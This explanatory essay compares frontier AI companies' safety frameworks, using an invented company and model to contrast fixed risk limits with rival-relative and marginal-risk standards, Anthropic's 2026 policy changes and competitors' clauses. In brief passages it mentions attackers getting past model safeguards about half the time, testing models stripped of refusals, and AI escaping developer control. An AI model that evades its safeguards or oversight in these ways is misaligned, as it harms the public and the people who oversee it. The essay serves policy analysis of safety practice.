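# Judging AI companies' safety commitments when competitors set a low bar

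## What safety commitments are and how a bar is set

A safety commitment is an AI company's public statement of what it will or won't do to limit harm from its AI. Commitments from frontier companies, which develop models at or near the highest current level of capability, draw the most attention. Since 2023, many of these companies have gathered their commitments into a safety framework, a published policy for finding, assessing and reducing severe risks from their models. Typical risks are help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape their developers' control. Several outside groups now publish scorecards that grade the companies side by side.

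For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, received the highest grade, a C+. The Institute wrote that even the strongest companies "remain far from meeting adequate safety expectations".

First place means only that the panel rated the other eight companies lower, so a company can win by being slightly less careless than careless competitors. The letter grade carries different information because the experts marked against absolute scales rather than by rank, so all nine companies could have earned an A, or all nine an F. The grade is also an average of marks that, for Anthropic, ranged from a B+ for sharing information to a D+ for its preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Interpreting such a result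 takes some knowledge of what the companies promise and the standards people use to judge those promises.

### Inside a safety framework

METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, compared twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks differ a good deal, but the elements the paper lists form a rough sequence. In an invented example, Company A has nearly finished training a model, A-4, which turns out to be good at biology.

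A's staff begin with a threat model, a plausible account of how the model could lead to catastrophe. In theirs, a person with an undergraduate science degree gets step-by-step help from A-4, then produces and releases a known pathogen. The choice matters because staff are unlikely to test for a danger that nobody wrote down. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research were the most common choices in METR's comparison. Meta's framework at that time covered only cyber, chemical and biological risks. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute credited Meta with provisions on loss of control as well.

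Company A next sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which its framework calls for stronger safeguards. It chooses "significant help to a person with basic technical training in making a biological weapon", which is close to the wording Anthropic used in 2025. Two honest people can disagree about whether a test result shows "significant" help, and the Index's reviewers complained that companies rarely put numbers on their thresholds. Company A does give a number. It will count the threshold as crossed if novices with A-4 get at least twice as far as novices with a search engine.

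An evaluation tests whether a model is over the line. To evaluate A-4, A recruits forty volunteers with no laboratory experience and gives them a harmless stand-in task of twenty steps. Volunteers with a search engine complete six steps on average and those with A-4 complete fourteen, which puts the model over the line.

The result is meaningful only if testers draw out everything the model can do, for instance by using a version without its trained refusals. Otherwise A-4 may look incapable when it is just refusing to help. METR found commitments to this kind of full testing in seven of the twelve frameworks. Experiments with human volunteers are even rarer. The Index's reviewers found that none of the nine companies had run one on the flagship model under review.

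Real evidence is seldom as clear as fourteen against six. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the protections on new models without first having to prove the danger, because their own tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons.

Company A now needs safeguards, meaning measures that lower the chance of harm. It adds filters that block dangerous questions and monitors accounts for suspicious use. It also tightens security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them could run A-4 without filters. Then it pays outsiders to attack the safeguards. Some attacks will probably succeed, since Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers with ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half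 the time. Somebody then has to judge whether the remaining risk is small enough.

The decision-maker's choice shows how much force a framework has. Company A's safety committee finds that the filters leak and advises a two-month delay, but the chief executive knows that a rival will launch next week. If A has made a pause commitment, a pledge to delay training or release until adequate safeguards are ready, the committee can cite it. The commitment may not help much if the chief executive can overrule the committee.

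Companies' decision-making arrangements vary. The Index's reviewers noted that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, that it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives, and that xAI had defined no decision-making authority. They credited Anthropic for having a named officer for its policy but faulted it for having no independent audit of its safety evaluations. Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison had conditions for stopping a release, and eight had conditions for stopping development.

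### Where the frameworks came from

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic put the first example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, into effect on 19 September of that year. A later version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic defined levels of capability, set required protections for each, and promised to pause if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level.

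Governments then asked the rest of the industry for something similar. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK government and its South Korean counterpart announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The group included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, along with firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. An online archive of AI policies keeps the text as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In it the companies undertook to:

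- publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and explain how they chose them;
- assign responsibility for the work inside the company and report publicly on how it was going;
- in the extreme case, not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

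The last promise is strong, but its force depends on the second, because each company sets its own thresholds. The text gives no figure for intolerable risk and no penalty for a breach, and the signatories kept the right to change their approach if they explained the change publicly. They did accept that it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds, but this is hard to do when the thresholds depend on words like "significant".

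Four more companies joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of the twenty signatories as having published a framework by December 2025. IBM and Samsung had published a different kind of document, and the other six had published no framework. Two of those six, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had none when the Future of Life Institute graded them in July 2026, more than two years after Seoul.

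Since then, lawmakers have begun to require these frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 obliges large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. Meanwhile, the promises in the frameworks have become weaker. The Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) said this suggested that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement ready.

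### Four things a comparison can measure

A reader can compare companies by what each one promises, what it does, what it discloses, or how its models behave. The Index covers all four under separate headings and averages the results. A company often does well on one and poorly on another, so a reader who mistakes one for another will misjudge it.

Promises are the easiest to compare because anyone can read them, but it is harder to establish whether a company keeps them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), a background sheet for an earlier Index, records that Google DeepMind and Meta had published frameworks but that it was unclear how far they had put them into practice. It lists Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, based on Anthropic's own answers to a survey.

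A company can also do more than it has promised. Since February 2026, Anthropic has not committed to pausing regardless of what its rivals do, though it later added a line to its policy clarifying that it could. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Someone who had read only the policy would not have predicted this, but because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can also choose to end it.

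A company that publishes little may be careless, or it may be careful but secretive, and the Institute concedes that it often cannot tell which. For example, it could not assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. It also could not independently verify what they did disclose. A high mark for openness therefore means that a company has given outsiders useful information about its conduct, which they still need to verify.

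A model's behaviour can be tested directly, whatever the company has written. Alibaba Cloud has no published framework, yet its models did better on safety benchmarks than one of the Index's reviewers had expected. But such tests cover only models the company has already built, under test conditions, and reviewers pointed out that serious harms occurred in actual use despite good scores. The tests are also little help in predicting what the company would do with a far more capable model next year, which is what a safety framework mainly covers.

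### Fixed standards, relative standards and marginal risk

Whichever of these a comparison measures, it also needs a bar. A fixed, or absolute, standard is a test of safety that does not depend on how other companies perform. Under a speed limit of 50, for example, a driver doing 90 is speeding even if every other car is doing 120. A relative standard compares a company with its competitors, as a ranking does.

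Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to the risk already present from other available models. Like rank, it is a relative measure, but the two are distinct.

The table below shows three invented companies, each with one model. The figures are the annual chances, in a million, that somebody causes a catastrophe with the help of the models in question. We assume society has decided to accept no more than 10 in a million from any one company.

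| Company | Rank | Risk if its model were the only one | Compared with the limit of 10 | Marginal risk, given the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 40 | 4 times over | 5 |
| B | 2nd | 120 | 12 times over | 35 |
| C | 3rd | 300 | 30 times over | 215 |

Company A is by far the safest of the three, but its risk is still four times the acceptable level under the fixed standard, so it fails regardless of how badly B and C behave.

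A does much better when judged by marginal risk. With all three models available, the total risk is 355 in a million. Without A's model, it would still be 350, because most people who would have misused that model could use B's or C's instead. A's model therefore adds 5 in a million, so A would pass if the limit of 10 applied to added risk.

The three marginal risks add up to 255 in a million, but the total is 355, so 100 in a million is not counted in any company's marginal risk. It comes from misuse that more than one of the models would make possible, so removing any single model would not prevent it. If the three companies had released identical models, each could have truthfully said that it added almost no risk, even with the total far above the limit.

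How much risk a model appears to add depends on the baseline the company compares it with. In the wordings that METR collected in December 2025, OpenAI measured a model's help with biological and chemical threats against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measured added harm against a world without generative AI. Because these baselines don't change, a rival's new release doesn't make a company's model look safer, so in practice each test works like a fixed standard.

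Meta asked instead whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Read literally, this test has a moving baseline, because the model stops being unique once a competitor releases one with the same ability. A company can therefore make its bar depend on its rivals through how it defines a threshold, even without an explicit competitor clause, meaning a passage that makes its safeguards depend on what rivals do.

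### Four views of what a commitment is worth

People who accept all of this still disagree about how to judge a company in A's position. Some hold that it is safe enough only when the risk from its own models falls below a set level, whatever anyone else is doing. Others reply that a company that holds back alone may leave the world no safer, so it should be judged by how much risk it adds to what its rivals have released. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out a more hopeful position under the name "Race to the Top", in which a careful company leads its competitors to raise their standards because they want the same recruits and customers. Still others, including Amodei, want the law to set the bar for every frontier company at once.

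## The view that safety must be judged against a fixed level of risk

People who would hold AI companies to a fixed standard base their argument on what causes harm. Whether A-4, the model in the invented example, helps somebody release a pathogen depends on what it can do, who can use it and how well its safeguards work. If a fourth company opened with no safeguards at all, Company A would be safer than three rivals instead of two, but A-4 would be as dangerous as before.

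The Future of Life Institute's panel, which also graded on an absolute scale, failed three of its nine companies: xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that if companies take into account the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will. A fixed limit removes this excuse. Setting the limit early also helps, because a company with a finished model and a launch date has strong reasons to decide that the model's risk is acceptable.

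### How aviation and nuclear power set their limits

Other dangerous industries use a risk tolerance, a stated amount of risk that a company may not exceed. It is usually a maximum probability of a particular harm over a set period.

In US civil aviation, the probability of any failure that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one catastrophic event in 114,155 years of flying by a single plane.

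The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how engineers arrive at the figure of one in a billion. They start with a target of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. They then assume that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, and allow each failure a hundredth of the total, or less than one accident in a billion hours.

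The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its safety goals in 1986. For people living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. For example, if other accidents kill 500 people in a million each year, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.5. A second goal applies the same 0.1% to deaths from cancer. The NRC describes the goals as a policy statement that influenced its later decisions, not a regulation.

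These goals compare a plant's risk with the ordinary dangers of life, so its owner can't meet them by showing that another plant is more dangerous.

Koessler and colleagues also describe the two limits that the UK sets for its nuclear industry. A member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries that use two limits also require the operator to keep reducing any risk that falls between them until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

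Someone still has to choose the fixed limit. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, limits in different industries and countries range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, according to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite. Scientific evidence alone can't settle the choice, because it depends on how much a society values the activity and fears the accident. Regulators chose the limits in aviation and nuclear power. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on certifying AI systems, argues that public bodies should also choose the acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, and that no major jurisdiction has yet done so.

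### From a tolerance to a safeguard

Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management, propose a way to turn a risk tolerance such as "one in a billion" into a rule that engineers at an AI company can follow. The company states its tolerance and builds a risk model, which lists the steps from an AI model's abilities to the harm, with an estimated probability for each. It uses the risk model to choose two measurable indicators. One is of capability, such as a test score. The other is of how well the safeguards work, with a minimum level that they must reach once the capability score passes a certain point.

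Company A could apply this to A-4 as follows, with invented numbers throughout.

A will tolerate at most a 10-in-a-million chance per year that somebody uses A-4 to release a pathogen that kills at least 1,000 people.

A's staff and outside experts estimate that two people a year will try to get A-4's help with such an attack. They also estimate that 1 in 1,000 of those who get its help will produce a working pathogen, and that one in ten of those pathogens will kill at least 1,000 people. Nuclear engineers break up the problem in a similar way, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). They estimate how often a reactor core will be damaged, then the chance that radiation escapes, then the harm to people outside.

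With no safeguards, the yearly risk is 2 × 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 200 in a million. This is twenty times the tolerance.

**The capability indicator.** The 1-in-1,000 estimate is for a model as capable as A-4. Novices using A-4 completed fourteen of the twenty steps in A's trial. The estimate would rise or fall with the model's capability.

To reduce the risk from 200 in a million to 10 in a million, the safeguards must stop at least 95% of the people who try to get help. Company A pays outsiders to attack its filters, and 20% of them succeed, so the risk is 40 in a million, the figure for Company A in the earlier table. The company has to cut the outsiders' success rate from 20% to 5% before it can release the model.

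The same calculation gives a rule for models that A hasn't built yet:

| Steps novices complete with the model | Chance that a person with its help makes a working pathogen | Yearly risk without safeguards | Most attempts the safeguards may let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 1 in 20,000 | 10 in a million | 100% |
| 14 of 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 200 in a million | 5% |
| 18 of 20 | 1 in 200 | 1,000 in a million | 1% |

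The first row shows that the capability threshold belongs at eight steps, so any model that takes novices further needs safeguards. Company A had set its threshold at twelve steps because "twice as far as a search engine" seemed a sensible definition of significant help. Under that rule, it could have released an eleven-step model without safeguards and exceeded its own risk tolerance while believing it had kept its promise.

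Campos and colleagues stress that any two of the three quantities determine the third. Once A has fixed its tolerance and measured the model, it can't choose how strong the safeguards must be. If A builds the eighteen-step model and can't get its filters below 5%, it must either pause development until it can or make the model worse at biology.

The budget for biology shrinks if A's 10 in a million must also cover other harms. If A reserves half of it for cyberattacks, A-4's biology filters can let through at most 2.5%.

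No company currently works this way. Campos and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no AI developer explicitly set a risk tolerance of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and all twelve scored below 25% on this point. Companies instead set capability thresholds, often using phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds too imprecise to enforce consistently.

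### Who asks for a fixed standard

The SaferAI researchers want the full procedure, with regulators setting the tolerance. Until regulators do, they want each company to publish its own tolerance and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. Koessler and colleagues, at GovAI, make a more limited proposal. They want companies to define risk limits now and use them to help set capability thresholds, but not yet to base release decisions on risk estimates alone.

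Supporters of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international campaign, ask for clear and verifiable limits on risks that nobody should take. These limits would be more like the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons than like aviation safety standards, because a ban doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability.

The most prominent recent verdict of this kind is *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised and published on 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's initial public offering. The signers say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for regulation that suited it. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

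Alongside the statement, the Center also accused Anthropic specifically of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, of dropping, in February, its unilateral commitments to pause, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The signers included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe. They also included Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible.

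The signatories are so mixed that their signatures are weak evidence of support for any particular limit on risk. Verdon, for one, presumably doesn't want a strict limit. The statement sets no tolerable level of risk and gives no test that a safe company would pass. Part of its complaint is about honesty. Its introduction describes Anthropic's rivals as running the same race, but singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. A fixed standard would have to apply to those rivals too, and nothing in the statement suggests that they would meet it.

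Two other signers, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, lead the Future of Life Institute. Four months earlier, the institute's panel had ranked Anthropic first, but with a grade of only C+, so the ranking is compatible with their signing.

Anthropic had answered a similar accusation in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving the company, said that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy.

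The claim about the strongest safeguards may well be true, but it only compares the company with its competitors, and Coxon's complaint covered them too. The tests and the policy are more relevant because they could in principle show that the risk is low, though it is unclear whether anyone can show that in practice.

### Whether anyone can measure the risk

In the worked example, Company A measured how far volunteers got with a task and how many testers got past its filters, but it had to guess how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed and how many people would die.

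The calculated risk depends heavily on such guesses. Two sensible experts might read the same papers and still disagree, with one estimating that 1 in 10,000 people with A-4's help would produce a working pathogen and the other estimating 1 in 100. With filters that let through 20% of attempts, the first estimate gives a yearly risk of 4 in a million, which is comfortably within the tolerance. The second gives 400 in a million, which is forty times the tolerance.

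Koessler and colleagues regard the difficulty of estimating AI risk as the main argument against relying on risk limits. Aviation has a long record of accidents and flight hours, whereas AI has few past incidents to count, and nobody understands well how the models work or why they fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided, since companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about who might want to misuse them.

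Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's current policy, states the objection more sharply in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal defence of the February changes. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stricter protections, called ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models carried little risk of helping novices with weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

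Karnofsky once expected that a company would cross a recognisable line, and that it could then raise the alarm and governments would listen. He now thinks companies may spend a long time in the grey zone, and that a company that stopped work there would seem to be raising a false alarm.

He also thinks that strict limits can distort the measurements. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't. He doesn't believe that the company made unreasonable calls, but the admission is notable because he worked on the policy full time. Koessler and colleagues had predicted the problem in 2024, when they warned that risk limits give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. They proposed having regulators check the estimates, or requiring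 outside assessors who each judge only one step on the path to harm, which would make it harder for a company to influence the total because no assessor would see it.

### Uncertainty as a reason for margin

Advocates of a fixed standard can accept most of this and draw the opposite conclusion. If Company A doesn't know whether the risk is 4 or 400 in a million, it has not shown that A-4 is within the limit. It should plan for the higher figure and use filters that let through no more than 0.5% of attempts. Stelling and colleagues likewise want safety margins in capability thresholds, because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly.

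Older industries don't rely on probabilities alone either. Nuclear engineers calculate the chances of thousands of accident sequences, but they also design the plant conservatively to withstand a limited set of accidents, without asking how likely each one is. US aviation rules similarly require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure seems.

Sometimes a regulator sets safety requirements without relying on a probability. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current US guidance on aircraft systems, explains that nobody can determine the probabilities of the many situations in which passengers might have to evacuate a plane. The FAA therefore requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability for some cabin safety equipment, rather than letting manufacturers match whatever their competitors installed.

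If the lower estimate for A-4 was right, A's safety margin has kept a useful model from its customers unnecessarily. Koessler and colleagues treat this as a choice between two kinds of mistake, stopping something safe and releasing something dangerous, and better data can make both rarer without settling which is worse. For a harm that could kill thousands of people who never agreed to the risk, there is a good case for preferring to stop something safe.

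Anthropic's experience suggests that a safety margin can work when suitable safeguards are feasible. The company was in the grey zone in May 2025 and strengthened its protections anyway. Karnofsky believes it would not have achieved the same resistance to misuse without something like its policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

By early 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would reach the next level of abilities, for which the old policy implied protecting the weights from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky cites a RAND study that found that degree of security "currently not possible", and he saw no plausible way to meet the requirement in time without something like a pause, perhaps for years. The rule that Campos and colleagues propose would require the company to stop. Karnofsky replies that stopping might be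 right if the rest of the industry did the same, which he considers implausible. That part of the disagreement would remain even if Anthropic could measure its own risk perfectly, because it depends on what other companies would do in the meantime.

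## The view that risk should be judged against what rivals release

People at risk from a catastrophe care about its total probability and have little reason to care which company's model would cause it. A company that wants to lower that probability therefore has to consider what would happen if it stopped. If its competitors would carry on anyway, stopping might achieve little or even make things worse.

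Anthropic has based its safety framework on this reasoning since February 2026. It argues that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others went ahead without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

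The argument combines two claims. The first, about marginal risk, is that Company A's safeguards protect nobody if attackers can get the same help from a rival's model. The second, about influence, is that the industry as a whole is safer with A at the front than without it. The claims need different evidence, and A could be right about only one of them.

### Karnofsky's case against stopping alone

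Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is mostly about influence. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". In the political climate of early 2026, he expected a pause to look like a false alarm and to make it easier for competitors to raise money and hire. The company that paused would also lose bargaining power, because an offer to call the race a draw is most credible when it comes from the leader.

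Karnofsky also rejects a popular comparison with the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, both players would be better off if both held back, but each does better by going ahead, whatever the other does. An enforceable agreement would solve the problem. Karnofsky doesn't think AI companies are in this position, because some of them would welcome a rival's pause. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma also gains when the other holds back. His conclusion needs the stronger claim that some companies would rather race than slow down together, and he declines to name any such companies.

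Some people inside the companies want a joint slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." But employees don't set their company's strategy. Axios also reports fear among US labs and policymakers that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI argued in June that democratic governments, not "private companies acting alone", must decide the rules.

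Karnofsky can imagine a company pausing alone as the best way to raise an alarm, and he has a private document on the circumstances that would call for it. But he objects to promising a pause in advance, because the right decision would depend on the politics of the moment and on who would find the company's evidence convincing, and he can't turn that into a clear rule. Without a promise, though, the company would decide whether to pause when commercial pressure to continue was strongest, which is the problem that a limit set early is supposed to solve.

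### From an emergency exception to a new starting point

The original proposal for safety frameworks, which METR made in 2023 with Karnofsky's help, included an exception for companies with reckless rivals. METR suggested that a company could continue its work if others' work posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

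*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's version of this view expanded. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a "clearly bad actor" working so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped, where AI would help with the defence. Even then, Anthropic would loosen restrictions only in consultation with governments.

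In October 2024, Anthropic broadened the exception so that it no longer required a bad actor or an imminent catastrophe. It now applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could then lower its own required safeguards because the extra risk from its models would be "small". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

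This wording stayed in a footnote until the February 2026 rewrite, which reversed the arrangement. As GovAI explains, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if competitors adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

If Company A knew exactly what its rivals were doing, it would end up with the same safeguards under both arrangements, strong if its rivals were careful and weaker if they were careless. If it didn't know, it would keep its strong safeguards under the old arrangement until it had grounds to relax them, whereas under the new one it would not have to do anything extra until it had strong evidence about all its rivals. Companies know little about each other's safeguards, so the starting level will often determine the outcome.

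Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the requirements at higher levels would be very hard for a single company to meet. It could have kept the old structure and defined those levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

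The GovAI researchers disliked the change at first but came round to it. They reason that if Anthropic had kept its pause commitment, it could have either fallen behind or used the exception, which would have given it a motive to argue that its extra risk was small even when it wasn't. They think it is better to drop a promise openly than to keep one the company won't follow. But they also point out that a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and they doubt that a report admitting to high risk while the company carries on would get the same reaction.

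### What Anthropic promises now

Since February, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its commitment and its recommendation are close for the threat in the A-4 example, a novice who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 ones, and expects to meet the industry recommendation.

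The gap is much wider for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such AI make a strong argument that nobody, including the most capable states and the developer's own chief executive, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Its own promises are ambitious security research projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and better internal attacks on its safeguards. Anthropic could do all of this and still be unable to make that argument.

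The new policy also adds two publications, a Risk Report and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic must publish the report every three to six months, with an overall assessment of the danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally. The roadmap lists goals that Anthropic doesn't treat as binding but will grade itself on. GovAI considers both valuable, though Anthropic largely sets its own standards and judges whether it has met them. GovAI also found that, besides losing the pause commitment, the policy no longer includes nuclear and radiological risks among its categories and now only recommends protecting model weights against state-backed thieves.

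In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic sets out when it will go beyond its own plans. Two of the three promises there concern "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. A model can cross this threshold if AI progress is running at twice its previous pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its models? |
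|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make a strong argument that they have contained catastrophic risk | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell | Yes, until it does |
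| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Suppose Company A has accepted the same terms, and both it and a careless rival have highly capable models. Neither promise to delay applies, because A has no lead and not all of its competitors are careful. A single careless company at the frontier is enough to release A from both promises, even if every other company is as careful as A.

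In April, Anthropic added a line on pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and it leaves the decision with the company. Karnofsky describes the appendix as a signal of intentions that was never meant to solve the coordination problem, and he thinks both its benefits and its drawbacks are fairly small.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the top threshold, for automating AI research, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold, though it was uncertain. If a model that does cross it is coming soon, Anthropic's duty to delay depends on how close its competitors are and how careful they look.

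### When marginal risk is the reason for going ahead

Anthropic has made the marginal-risk argument harder to use quietly. If it decides that the industry's AI systems pose a high risk in absolute terms, and justifies going ahead partly by its own small contribution, its Risk Report must:

- compare its models' abilities and safeguards with those of competitors;
- explain how the comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
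- set out the benefits, if any, of keeping or improving its models;
- describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The trust is a separate body that Anthropic set up to protect its public mission.

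Anthropic has to do the extra analysis only once it has concluded that the industry's risk is high. A company in Karnofsky's grey zone might therefore go years without having to publish the comparison.

Karnofsky wrote in February that, in his view, Anthropic had not yet gone ahead with any high-risk system. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the part on misaligned models (those with aims their developers didn't intend) rests on eight claims about the company's own models and safeguards. One is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. None is that rivals' models are worse, so the company was still arguing in absolute terms about this danger.

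### The clauses of the other companies

Anthropic is one of several companies that refer to the risk of their models relative to competitors' models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with a safety framework did so by October 2025, openly or by implication. The wordings below are from that time.

OpenAI's clause, introduced in April 2025, is the most detailed. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards in an area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a model with dangerous capabilities in that area and no comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim.

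Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept a narrower provision that it may adjust its security if a model's capabilities aren't meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. It still called its security recommendations "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applied them.

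Taken literally, Meta's "uniquely enable" test makes its bar depend more on rivals than OpenAI's bar does. OpenAI has to announce that it is relaxing a safeguard. Under Meta's definition, however, a rival's release could mean that the model never needed the safeguard, so Meta would have nothing to announce. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the definition in practice.

Microsoft and Amazon were vaguer. Microsoft considered how much a model adds to what people can already do with available tools, including open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Amazon considered whether a model gives material help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", such as internet search. Those tools could include other companies' models, but Amazon didn't specify.

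### When an unguarded rival makes A's safeguards pointless

Suppose Company A has improved A-4's filters so that they let through only 5% of attempts. As before, two people a year want help with an attack, and the yearly risk without any safeguards is 200 in a million. Leaving aside Companies B and C, suppose a new rival, Company D, releases a model that is as good at biology as A-4 but has no filters.

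The marginal-risk argument is strongest when everyone whom A-4 refuses goes to D's model instead. The total risk is then 200 in a million whether or not A keeps its filters. The filters no longer save anybody, but they still cost money and annoy biologists who ask harmless questions.

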